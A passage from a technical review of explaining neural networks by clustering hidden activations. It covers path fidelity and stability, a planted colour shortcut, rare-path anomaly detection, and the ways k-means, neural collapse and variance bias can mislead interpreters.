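agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − d(xᵢ, xᵢ′)/L).

A change at one layer out of four gives that input an agreement of 75%.

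Purity compares the paths with the true labels, so it can be low because the paths are poor or because the network makes mistakes. Only the third measure compares the paths with the network's predictions. Each measure also has a trivial solution that scores well. A separate path for every input gives perfect purity but explains nothing. A single cluster at every layer gives the lowest possible complexity and perfect agreement, but every input then has the same path.

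### How paths multiply, and how to choose k

With ten clusters at each of four layers, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 possible paths, and a fifth such layer would raise that to 100,000. Doubling the number of clusters at all four layers multiplies the number of paths by 16.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler therefore try several values of k and choose the smallest at which fidelity levels off. İrsoy and Alpaydın prefer to start with a large k, because a small one forces different activations into the same cluster, whereas a large one only splits clusters more than necessary. Their advice works better for one or two layers than for four, because the extra clusters in each layer multiply the number of possible sequences.

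The trade-off is clear in a network that Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained to sort celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection into five groups: bald, black-haired, blond, brown-haired and grey-haired. They used five clusters at each of three hidden layers and varied the number of clusters for the output scores.

| Clusters for the output scores | Possible paths | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (scores ignored) | 125 | 78% |
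| 5 | 625 | 81% |
| 10 | 1,250 | 88% |
| 15 | 1,875 | about 90% |

Fidelity hardly improved beyond 15 clusters. As with MLM's fine groups, far fewer paths occur than are possible. With five clusters per layer, 10,000 images followed only 131 paths. The ten most common paths covered about 60% of the images, and the top 40 covered 93%. A person could look through 40 groups of images, though the other 91 paths might contain the unusual cases that an auditor cares about most.

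The forest is harder to read than the paths, because a user who wants to know how a path leads to a prediction would have to follow 100 trees. The forest's input has only 20 to 30 zeros and ones, so it can make a prediction for a path it has never seen by combining what it learned about each layer. A simpler stand-in would give each path the network's most common prediction among the training images on that path. The fidelity of this stand-in would measure more directly what a reader can learn from the paths.

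### A planted shortcut

To test whether paths reveal what a network relies on, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained one on images with a known shortcut. They added a small coloured square to each cat and dog picture from CIFAR-10. The square was red for cats and blue for dogs in 90% of the pictures. The network was right on 96.5% of test images with these squares, but on only 54% when the colours were random.

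They clustered the activations of four layers with 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters, which allows 24 paths. Three paths held all but three of the 10,000 images:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Colour of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | blue in 4,576 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | red in 4,567 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | a mixture of other colours |

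The colours separate the paths even more cleanly than the animals do. The first path contains 52 cats but only two red squares. Someone looking through the images on each path would probably notice the colour straight away.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also point out that purity fell from 0.96 to 0.54 when the colours became random. That adds little, because these figures are almost the same as the network's accuracy. When all the images on a path get the same prediction, the path's purity is the share the network gets right, as long as that share is at least half. Purity would have fallen in the same way if the shortcut had been a sound or a watermark that the paths didn't separate.

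The experiment is an easy case in some ways, because the researchers knew what to look for and the shortcut affected nearly every image. They also chose three clusters for the last layer after noticing a group that fitted neither colour. The best evidence that the network depends on colour is that its accuracy dropped when the colours changed, and measuring that drop didn't require clustering. Paths are useful earlier, before anyone knows which feature to change.

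### What the hair-colour paths contained

In the celebrity photographs, the paths suggested several cues that nobody had planted. One path to "grey hair" consisted of men in formal suits, while another mixed men and women in pictures with yellow and pink tints. One path to "blond hair" held mostly dark-blond women against warm backgrounds, and several brown-haired people whom the network had misclassified as blond. Another held platinum-blond people against stark black or white backgrounds, and the sample shown contained no misclassified images. The two blond paths differed only at the first layer.

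Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that background colour and gender most likely caused the errors on the first blond path. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the images could share other features that explain the errors. Changing the backgrounds of these photographs and checking whether the network's predictions change would test the role of background colour. CRAFT, a method for finding visual concepts in parts of images, also gave warm colours a high importance for the blond class, which offers some independent support.

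The headline fidelity of 90% is for a path that includes clusters of the output scores, which largely restate the prediction. Increasing the number of output-score clusters from 5 to 15 raised fidelity by nine points but revealed nothing more about how the network reached its output. The 78% fidelity from the three hidden layers alone is a better measure of what the earlier clusters capture.

The output scores alone, sorted into five clusters, gave a fidelity of 71%, and adding the hidden layers raised it to 81%. The hidden layers helped the forest only because sorting the scores into five clusters had discarded information. The exact scores determine the prediction, so the earlier layers would add nothing to them. The ten-point gain therefore doesn't measure how much the hidden layers contribute to the decision.

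### When small changes alter the path

Kroeger and Bindschaedler summarise the paths' stability as 96% agreement when they add random noise to the photographs, but agreement depends heavily on the amount of noise. Up to a noise level of 0.10, at least 97% of cluster assignments stayed the same. At 0.25, agreement was 90%, and at 0.50 and above, it was below 40%. They report the network's accuracy at these levels as at least 99%, then 93%, then 73%. These figures apparently count predictions that the noise did not change, since the network is right on only about 86% of ordinary validation images.

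Averaging agreement over layers can also make paths look more stable than they are. If agreement averages 90% over four layers, and each image that changes cluster does so at only one layer, 40% of the images have a different path.

Shifting the photographs had a larger effect than rotating them. Shifts of up to 5% of the image's width and height cut agreement to 80.6%, while 91.1% of predictions stayed the same. Rotations of up to 10 degrees cut agreement to 91.6%, while 96.3% of predictions stayed the same. Kroeger and Bindschaedler suggest monitoring paths as an early warning, since paths change before predictions do. But an activation close to a k-means border can cross it after a tiny change that makes no difference to the later layers. A changed path is a useful warning only if images whose paths change are more likely to be misclassified later, or after a slightly larger change.

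### A larger network

Clustering every layer of a deep network is impractical. The image network ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks and an output layer, and 20 clusters at each would allow 20¹³ paths, or about 80 million billion. Kroeger and Bindschaedler instead clustered three of the blocks with k = 20 and the output scores with k = 100, which allows 800,000 paths.

They ran 150,000 photographs through the network and found 28,712 different paths. They point out that this is only 3.6% of the possible paths, but 150,000 photographs couldn't have followed more than 19% of them. The 100 most common paths covered 17% of the photographs, and the top 1,000 covered 47%. The other 27,712 paths had fewer than three photographs each on average, too few to tell what those photographs have in common.

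To describe so many paths, Kroeger and Bindschaedler compared groups of photographs whose paths differed at only one layer. They asked a language model, GPT-4o mini, to name the visual feature that set each group apart. At the first block, the names included "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones". At a later block, they distinguished clear skies from cloudy ones, and natural perches from man-made ones. Some names, such as "forms", "shapes" and "light", were too vague to help. The names also describe only differences that people can see in the photographs, and the network might have separated the groups by something else.

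### Rare paths as a sign of unusual inputs

An image unlike anything in the training data may follow a path that few training images followed. Kroeger and Bindschaedler built a detector on this idea. For each layer, it reduces the activation to six numbers, such as the average, the largest value and the variance, and clusters them with a Gaussian mixture instead of the k-means described so far. If a new image fits its cluster worse than nearly all the training images do, the detector replaces that cluster's number in the path with −1. It flags the image if the whole path is rare enough.

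The researchers tested the method with three collections of familiar images and seven kinds of unusual input for each, including random noise and photographs of other subjects. The table gives averages over the seven kinds and, in each column, compares the method with the best of three others. The last two columns show the share of unusual inputs missed when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

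| Familiar images | AUC, best other method | AUC, rare paths | Missed, best other method | Missed, rare paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 0.94 | 0.97 | 25% | 7% |
| House numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 | 21% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 65% | 7% |

These are strong results, especially on CIFAR-10. However, Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose the number of clusters using 10,000 images from a large random collection that also supplied one of the seven kinds of unusual input. The detector's success also doesn't depend on the paths being a good explanation, because a path can be rare simply because the six summary numbers are unusual, even if its clusters don't correspond to anything that matters for the prediction.

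### What a forest that predicts the output proves

If a random forest can predict a network's output from the path, then the path carries information about the output. How much information it carries depends on how well the forest could do without the path. If the network predicts "brown hair" for 40% of the photographs, a forest that ignores the path and always predicts "brown hair" has a fidelity of 40%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) cites earlier findings that even networks with random weights can support accurate predictions of this kind. A good comparison would be to cluster the activations in each layer of an untrained copy of the network, then train a forest to predict the trained network's outputs from those paths.

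A high score would still not show that the network computes its output by the steps in the path. The forest is a kind of probe, a simple model trained to predict something from hidden activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe can succeed by picking up a feature that is only correlated with its target, and that later layers may never use what the probe finds. Suppose a layer's clusters separate bright photographs from dark ones, the later layers don't use brightness, and the network classifies 90% of the bright photographs as cats and 90% of the dark ones as dogs. The forest can predict the output 90% of the time from brightness alone, even though changing the brightness would not change the network's prediction.

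Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They took a probe that reads from the model's activations whether a statement is true, and broke the activations down into thousands of features. They ranked the features once by their weight in the probe and once by how sensitive the model's own answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

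They then removed features and checked whether the model changed its answer between "True" and "False". Removing features at the top of both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap was narrower, 12% against 8.5%, when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The equivalent test for a cluster path would shift an input's activation from one cluster to another and check whether the network's output changes as the path implies.

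A network can also reach the same output by different internal routes. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, searched for an order of revealing the parts of an image that would restore a network's original prediction as quickly as possible. When they then switched off the internal channels that had supported the prediction on the full image, the partly revealed images kept about 80% of their score. The network was therefore mostly reaching the same answer through other channels, which comparing outputs alone couldn't have shown.

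İrsoy and Alpaydın also describe the network as a machine that moves from one discrete state to the next. This is accurate only if the cluster at one layer largely determines the cluster at the next. In a counterexample from the planted-shortcut experiment, 5,419 images shared the clusters 1 → 0 → 0, but 847 of them ended in a different final cluster from the rest. The output scores depend only on the activations of the layer before, so those activations must have differed between the two groups in some way that the clustering discarded.

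Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, make this requirement explicit for sequences over time. They followed one middle layer of a language model as it worked through mathematics problems, with one activation for each token, or piece of text. If xₜ is the full internal state at step t and zₜ is a simplified version of it, they require that

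I(zₜ₊₁; zₜ, xₜ) ≈ I(zₜ₊₁; zₜ),

where I measures how much the quantities after the semicolon reveal about the next simplified state. In other words, once the simplified state is known, the full state should add almost nothing to a forecast of the next one.

Running k-means on the raw hidden activations produced a sequence of clusters that switched at seemingly arbitrary points and mostly followed individual words. The sequences were steadier when a small network was first trained to compress the activations into a form that predicts its own next state, and k-means was run on that form. The clusters then lined up with phases such as setting up a problem, manipulating symbols and checking a result. The same requirement, that each state predicts the next, could be applied across layers by measuring how well the cluster at one layer predicts the cluster at the next, and how much the full activation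 improves that prediction.

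## What structure of the network can the clusters lose?

k-means replaces each hidden activation with the number of its nearest centroid, so every difference within a cluster disappears. The loss is harmless if the later layers treat the whole cluster in the same way. But k-means works only from the distances between activations and takes no account of what the later layers do with them.

### A perfect fit to the wrong rule

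Suppose the absolute-value network, with hidden units h₁ = ρ(x₁) and h₂ = ρ(−x₁), receives the inputs x₁ = −1, 1, 9 and 10. Their hidden activations are (0, 1), (1, 0), (9, 0) and (10, 0). The first input lies in one activation cell and the other three in another.

With k = 2, k-means groups −1 with 1, and 9 with 10. W is 1.5 for this split and 48.7 for the split by activation pattern. The first region merges inputs from two cells, and the border between the regions divides the positive cell.

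The problem doesn't show in the local models' fidelity, which is perfect on the four inputs. The network outputs 1 for both inputs in the first region, so a flat line at 1 fits them, and the line x₁ fits the other two. But the flat line implies that the output doesn't depend on x₁, while the network's slope is −1 at the first input and +1 at the second. This makes the local model wrong on new inputs. The gate assigns every input with x₁ below about 4.99 to the first region, so the local model predicts 1 at x₁ = −10, 0 and 4, where the network outputs 10, 0 and 4.

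K-means reaches the same clusters from any two of the four points, so a bad starting position doesn't explain the result. Even if it starts from the split by activation pattern, it doesn't keep that split. The split's centroids are (0, 1) and (6.67, 0), and the activation (1, 0) moves to the first cluster because it is closer to that centroid.

This happens because each cell of this network is a ray in the hidden layer that starts at the origin, and the rays are close together only near the origin. k-means tends to separate strong activations from weak ones on the same ray and to group weak ones from different rays. Clustering the on/off patterns would avoid this.

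Merging cells is sometimes reasonable. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, found that nearly every image in a set of handwritten digits was in its own cell, so any short description has to merge cells. Most cells have different slopes, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, but the differences can be small.

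To find out how much the differences matter, Sattelberg and colleagues ran k-means on the linear functions themselves. For each of the ten outputs, they took the slopes and constant that the network uses for each image, clustered them, and replaced each image's function with the nearest cluster centre. The table shows the share of test images that each version classified correctly.

| Clusters per output | One hidden layer | Small convolutional | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
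|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8% | 67.7% | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 96.6% | 81.7% |
| 1,000 | 95.1% | 95.9% | 97.0% | 89.8% |
| Original network | 96.0% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

Ten linear functions per output thus kept most of the accuracy of three of the networks, but much less of ResNet's. These figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity, and Sattelberg and colleagues warn that small differences in accuracy may hide meaningful differences in what the networks do. The problem comes from the region {−1, 1}, which merges cells with opposite slopes.

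### The same function, different clusters

The clusters also depend on how a network represents its function. In the eight-point example, dividing h₁ by ten and compensating in its outgoing weight changed the clusters. Multiplying h₁ by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten changes them again, so that k-means isolates x₁ = 3, with a W of about 143, compared with 404 for the split by sign.

| First hidden unit | Regions | Slope of the local model at x₁ = −1 | Slope at x₁ = 1 |
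|---|---|---|---|
| ρ(x₁) | {−3, −1} and {1, 3} | −1 | 1 |
| ρ(0.1x₁) | {−3} and {−1, 1, 3} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ρ(10x₁) | {−3, −1, 1} and {3} | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All three networks compute |x₁| exactly. But someone who clustered the second network's hidden activations would conclude that the output rises between −1 and 1, and someone who clustered the third's would conclude that it falls.

Standardising each unit makes the three versions identical again, but it can't remove every difference of this kind. Suppose we add a third unit, ρ(x₂), with an outgoing weight of zero, so that the output stays the same. Since x₂ is −10 or 10, the new unit is 0 for half the points and 10 for the other half. The split by the sign of x₁ now has a W of 208, while the split by x₂, which has no effect on the output, has a W of 24. Clustering the hidden activations is now as misleading as clustering the raw inputs.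 After standardising, the split by the sign of x₁ has the lower W, at 13.3 against 16, but adding a second copy of the new unit raises it to 21.3 and leaves the W of the split by x₂ at 16.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study this freedom in general. In a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions, any invertible matrix Q gives

W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁),

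so the hidden activations W₁x can become QW₁x while the output stays the same. Q can rotate the activations, stretch them or squash them, and k-means responds to the stretching and squashing.

They also took a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, and adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before, though its output scores may have changed, so its function may not have stayed the same. But changes that keep the function exactly the same, such as rescaling units, duplicating them and adding useless ones, also removed the visible organisation by digit.

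No ordinary training run would produce elephants, and Braun and colleagues offer a reason why. If small random errors disturb the weights of a linear network, the expected loss grows with

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where H holds the hidden activations of all the training inputs. Networks that keep this sum as small as possible have no freedom left except to rotate or reflect their activations, which leaves all distances unchanged. Multiplying a unit by ten multiplies its share of the first term by 100. In tests on ReLU networks, the versions with rescaled, duplicated or useless units also lost accuracy faster under such errors than the originals did.

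Training that starts from small weights, or that penalises large ones, pushes towards these economical solutions. The distances between a trained network's hidden activations therefore usually reflect its task to some extent. But they depend on how the network was trained as well as on the function it computes, and a user who receives only the finished weights may not know how it was trained.

### Where squared distance misleads

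Even when the units are sensibly scaled, a large number of them can obscure the few that matter. Suppose one unit is 0 under one rule and 4 under another, and d other units carry independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance is 2d between two inputs that follow the same rule and 2d + 16 between two that follow different rules. With 10 noisy units, these averages are 20 and 36. With 1,000, they are 2,000 and 2,016, but individual squared distances typically vary by about 89 either way.

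Averaging over many inputs reduces this problem. If each cluster has m members and the layer has d noisy units, noise alone puts the two centroids at a squared distance of about 2d/m. With 1,000 noisy units, that distance is 40 for clusters of 50 inputs, which is more than the 16 that comes from the rule, but only 0.4 for clusters of 5,000. Clusters from a few hundred inputs and a wide layer are therefore less trustworthy than clusters from a large dataset. Real activations often vary in far fewer independent directions than there are units, which also reduces the problem.

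The shape of the groups matters as well as noise, because W is lowest for compact clusters. Suppose two groups of activations form parallel strips, 10 units long and 2 units apart. If each strip is its own cluster, the average squared distance to the centroid is 8.3. Cutting both strips in half across the middle reduces this to 3.1, so k-means puts half of each group in each cluster.

Sometimes the activations have no groups to find. Suppose the activations at some layer are spread evenly along a line as x goes from 0 to 1, and the later layers turn them into x². The slope increases steadily from 0 to 2, so there is no point where one rule replaces another. k-means still puts a border at 1/2 when k is 2, and at 1/3 and 2/3 when k is 3. The local models can still be faithful, since the best line on each piece stays within 1/(8k²) of the curve, which is 0.03 for two pieces and 0.008 for four.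 These regions are a convenient approximation, and it would be wrong to interpret their borders as places where the network changes its behaviour.

This situation is probably common in networks that predict quantities. According to *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026), their later layers can come to preserve the continuous structure of the target values. Running k-means on such a layer would tend to cut the predictions into bands, such as cheap, medium and expensive houses, whether or not the network uses different rules for each band.

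Users often rerun k-means from several random starts to check whether its clusters are real. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) compared clustering methods on different random splits of the same datasets, and k-means++, a version that spreads out its starting centroids, was one of the two most consistent on average. Stability checks are better at exposing a bad partition than at confirming a good one, since k-means returned the wrong regions for the four inputs from every start.

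### Large variance is not the same as importance

Clustering, like PCA, gives most weight to whatever varies most in the hidden layer. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether what varies most also matters most to the output. They trained a four-layer network to give two answers about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network gave both answers perfectly on new data, so the two features were equally important to its behaviour.

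In *Representation biases*, a later discussion of the experiment, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only around 5%.

These percentages translate directly into k-means. If a feature with two values explains a share R² of the variance, splitting the inputs by that feature gives

W = (1 − R²) W₁,

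where W₁ is the sum of squared distances when all the inputs form one cluster. Splitting by the easy feature therefore cuts W by more than half, while splitting by the hard one cuts it by about a twentieth. With k = 2, k-means will strongly favour the easy feature.

Fitting a linear model in each region would not recover what this partition leaves out. The hard answer depends on whether the sum of four random bits is odd, which is uncorrelated with any single bit, so a linear model would predict it no better than guessing. If the regions matched the easy feature exactly, fidelity would be 100% for the easy answer and about 50% for the hard one. Reporting only the average, 75%, would hide that the regions had missed one of the network's two tasks completely.

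Reducing the activations to fewer dimensions before clustering can remove the hard feature altogether. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance until they kept at least four components. t-SNE, a nonlinear method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, did somewhat better, but it also obscured the hard feature once the network had enough easy features to learn.

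The later calculation relied on the hard feature, even though that feature accounted for only a small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction that separated odd sums from even ones, and could flip every hard answer without changing any easy ones. This took a smaller push than flipping the easy answers.

Part of the imbalance came from the order in which the network learned the features. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, although the easy feature still dominated. Features present in 10% of the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of it. An auditor using k-means is therefore most likely to miss rules that are rare and complicated.

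The bias varies with the network's architecture and training, so there's no simple correction for it. In one set of image experiments, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while residual networks, which add shortcuts between layers, favoured shape. Combining dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, with certain training algorithms slightly reversed the usual bias towards easy features. Whitening the activations doesn't solve this either because, as Lampinen and colleagues note, only two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect the two answers.

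They also point out that if researchers use clustering to choose what to change in the network, a successful intervention confirms that the clusters matter but can't reveal a feature that the clustering missed.

### When the last layer collapses

In classifiers, the largest source of variance in the last hidden layer is often the class itself. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, continued to train image classifiers after they had stopped making mistakes on the training images. In three types of network and seven datasets, they observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

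- The activations of each class shrink towards their mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from their common centre and from one another. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
- The weights of the final layer line up with the class means.
- The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

On a fully collapsed layer, k-means with k equal to the number of classes can recover the classes with a W close to zero. The silhouette score will be excellent, and fidelity will be almost perfect because the network's last step now amounts to choosing the nearest centroid. But the regions are then just the predicted classes, and the distances between their centroids carry no information because they are all equal. For example, the cat centroid is as far from the dog centroid as from the lorry centroid, even if the network confuses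 cats with dogs far more often than with lorries.

Some finer structure can survive. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five unnatural pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five labels until it collapsed. For each pair, they then reduced the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE and ran k-means with k = 2. The ten clusters matched the original classes so well that a linear classifier trained on them identified the original class of 93% of new images. The separation within pairs was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

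This recovery depended on examining each label separately and using t-SNE to enlarge small differences. Clustering the whole layer with k = 5 would have found only the five labels. Each of the ten clusters is a kind of image, and the experiment did not test whether the network used different rules for different clusters.

The clusters also depend on when training stops. The network's activations formed ten clusters that matched the original classes before they collapsed into five. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues split each class at random into two labels. The activations again formed ten natural clusters first, then 20 that matched the arbitrary labels. Running k-means at two points a few hours apart in training could therefore produce different clusters, even if the network's accuracy had barely changed.

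Earlier layers are less affected, but researchers have found a weaker collapse in intermediate layers too. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) gives a reason not to treat collapsed classes as uniform. It builds a map of connections for each class at each layer, and finds that these maps vary more within a class during the same phase of training in which the activations vary less.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

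Tests on familiar data may not reveal any of these losses. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with small language models trained on strings of balanced brackets, such as "([]){}". The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the models had to predict which type should close next. This requires finding the most recent bracket still open.

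These models are transformers, in which each position in the string produces two vectors, a query and a key. The model draws information from earlier positions according to how well their keys match the current position's query. Friedman and colleagues ran k-means on the queries and keys from 1,000 training strings, then replaced every query and key in the second layer with its nearest centroid. The clusters here group positions within strings rather than whole inputs, but the test would work the same way for either.

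The simplified model agreed fairly well with the original on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, but clearly less well when the patterns were new or the nesting was deeper. The original handled new patterns almost perfectly and was correct about 75% of the time on deeper nesting, so the simplified model was losing something the original used to generalise. A second simplification, which kept only the main dimensions of the queries and keys, had the same weakness. With as few as four dimensions, it nearly matched the original's predictions on familiar patterns, but not on new ones.

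Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified vectors captured coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer ones. The coarse features were usually enough for familiar strings. Clustering data that includes deeper strings might reduce the gap, but a feature that varies little could still disappear, as the hard feature did in the previous experiment.

A simplified model can also misrepresent the original by being more accurate. When Friedman and colleagues made each position draw only on its best match, accuracy on deeply nested strings rose slightly. An auditor who studied only this version would have overestimated how well the original handles such strings.

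A similar gap appeared in larger models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages, though the study used dimensionality reduction there instead of clustering. The gap was largest for tasks that need one precise piece of information, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. All these models were small by current standards, and the study simplified one component at a time. The results show that the gap can occur, but not how large it would be in a modern language model.

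### Kolen's objection

Researchers had a related argument about recurrent networks in the 1990s. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a hidden state at each step. To explain such a network, some researchers clustered its hidden states and recorded which cluster followed which. This gave them a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed number of states according to the symbols it reads.

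In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen objected that nearness is the wrong test of whether two states are the same. In the theory of finite state machines, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Two hidden states can be almost identical and still lead to different outputs for some future input.

One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number at each step and drops the whole-number part. It outputs A if the result is in the lowest third of the range from 0 to 1, B if it's in the middle third and C if it's in the highest. If we start it at 0.300 and again at 0.301, the outputs are identical for the first seven steps. At the eighth, the first run is at 0.800 and outputs C, while the second is at 0.056 and outputs A. Smaller clusters only postpone this divergence, because halving the initial difference delays it by a single step.

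Kolen shows the same effect in a recurrent network with three hidden units. A thousand states that began within 0.01 of a common point were on both sides of the output boundary by the seventh step, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole range the network visits. A machine built from clusters of these states would seem to move between states at random, even though the network is deterministic.

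Kolen also objects that the choice of clusters can determine what kind of system seems to be at work. If we record at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right, we get runs of "left" and "right" of nearly equal length. Describing the set of all such records, for wheels of different speeds, takes a certain type of grammar. If we divide the circle into three parts instead, the records have three matching runs, and describing them takes a more powerful type of grammar, even though the wheel is no more complicated.

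A finite-state machine is sometimes the right description of a recurrent network. Wiles, Blair and Bodén note in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can reliably represent a machine's states as regions of their hidden space. But they also show that these networks can learn languages that no finite-state machine can process, and any fixed set of clusters must eventually fail on those languages.

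Kolen exempts feedforward networks, the main subject so far, because each of their layers keeps neighbouring points together. This is only partly reassuring, since a ReLU layer maps nearby inputs to nearby activations but can also map distant inputs to the same activation. A fixed number of layers limits how much the difference between two activations can grow, but the limit may be high, as ten layers that each double a difference multiply it by 1,024.

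### Checks on a partition

The basic check is to measure fidelity on inputs that were not used to form the regions or fit the local models. Friedman and colleagues' results are a reason to include inputs that differ from the training data in ways that matter for the intended use, such as longer texts or patients from another hospital. It also helps to report fidelity separately for each region and output, since an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

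Repeating the procedure shows how much the regions depend on chance. We can vary the starting centroids, the sample of inputs and, if possible, the random seed used to train the network. The numbering of the clusters is arbitrary, so we should compare two runs by counting how often they agree on whether a pair of inputs belongs together. Another quick test is to rescale a few hidden units, compensate in their outgoing weights and cluster again. If the regions change, they depend on something that has no effect on the network's output.

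Comparing slopes can reveal errors that matching outputs conceal. If a local model has the slope vector b, one measure of the mismatch in its region is

Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ) − b‖² / Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the network's slope at input xᵢ. It is 0 if all the slopes match. For the four inputs at the start of this section, it is 0 in the region {9, 10} and 1 in the region {−1, 1}, so it catches the error without any new data. In a network with thousands of tiny cells, however, the slope at a single point may reflect a wrinkle too small to matter. A fairer comparison there is to change each input by a realistic amount and check whether the network and the local model respond alike.

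Another check, used by Friedman and colleagues, replaces each activation with its centroid, runs the remaining layers and compares the output with the original. This tests whether the later layers depend on the information that clustering discards. A good region can fail, because its outputs can vary widely along a single straight line. Passing can also be misleading. The centroid of {−1, 1} is (0.5, 0.5), which gives the correct output of 1 for both inputs, but no input can produce that activation because h₁ and h₂ are never positive together. This region passes the check but fails the comparison of slopes, which is a good reason to use both.

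Many partitions will fail at least one of these checks, but some of them may still be useful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes clustering as a primitive form of explanation that simplifies a complex model's overall behaviour but is not usually very accurate. Lampinen and colleagues accept that the features easiest to find in a hidden layer can be real causes of a network's behaviour, even if they are not the only ones. Kolen grants that the objection to finite-state machines may not matter to an engineer who wants only the machine and will throw the network away.

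How much error is acceptable depends on the purpose. The coloured squares in the earlier cat and dog pictures stood out in just three groups of images, without exact local models. Even the clusters {−1, 1} and {9, 10} correctly separate inputs with small outputs from inputs with large ones, but they would be a poor guide to what happens when x₁ increases.

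## Can regions be made to follow the network's own structure?

k-means can put inputs with opposite slopes in one region, as it did with −1 and 1 in the absolute-value network. One remedy is to ignore distances and group inputs only if they have exactly the same activation pattern. Each region then lies inside a single activation cell, where a ReLU network is affine, so the weights give the exact local model and nobody has to fit one.

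### Grouping inputs with the same pattern

Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, tested this on a task with a known rule. The inputs had ten yes-or-no features, and the correct output, "(v₁ and v₃) or (v₂ and not v₃)", depended on only three of them. A network with six hidden units learned the task perfectly, and the inputs produced only three activation patterns. One pattern covered every input with the output 0. The other two matched the two halves of the rule, and in each of them the local model gave a slope of zero to the feature, v₁ or v₂, that does not appear in that half.

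When Picchiotti and Gori trained the network without a penalty on its units' activity, it was still right every time, but it had eight patterns, one for each combination of v₁, v₂ and v₃. Exact regions therefore depend on the network's training as well as on the rule it follows.

They also trained a network of the same size to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It was right for 77% of passengers and again had three patterns. One region held only third-class men, 4% of the passengers, and the network predicted that all of them died. Another held only first-class women, 16% of the passengers, and it predicted that all of them survived. Greater age raised the predicted chance of survival in that region and lowered it in the other two. But the remaining 80% of passengers were in one region, so the partition does not distinguish between most of them. The coefficients for sex and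 class in the two small regions are also hard to use, because changing either feature would probably move a passenger to another region, where a different local model applies.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) calculate the exact local model for one input at a time. Their method, ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3), records which units are on, deletes the others and multiplies the remaining weights together. They repeated the explanations of 15 test inputs with 50 random seeds. Re3 ranked the features identically every time, while the average rank correlation between LIME's runs ranged from 0.09 to 0.73 across datasets. Re3's consistency is guaranteed because it has no random steps. Its local models are also exact, unlike MASALA's.

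An exact local model is useful only as far as the edge of its cell. Barua and colleagues estimate the distance from an input to that edge as

minⱼ |zⱼ| / ‖wⱼ‖,

where zⱼ is the value of unit j before the ReLU and wⱼ holds its incoming weights. In a three-layer network for classifying iris flowers, the median distance was 0.11, with each feature rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. By this estimate, only 7% of the test flowers were more than 0.5 from an edge.

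The formula gives a distance between inputs for first-layer units, but a distance between hidden activations for later units. Suppose a second-layer unit has a value of 1 and an incoming weight vector of length 1, but its value changes by 10 when the input moves by 1. The formula gives a distance of 1, although the input is only 0.1 from the edge. Dividing the unit's value by the length of its gradient with respect to the input would correct this.

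### How many cells there are

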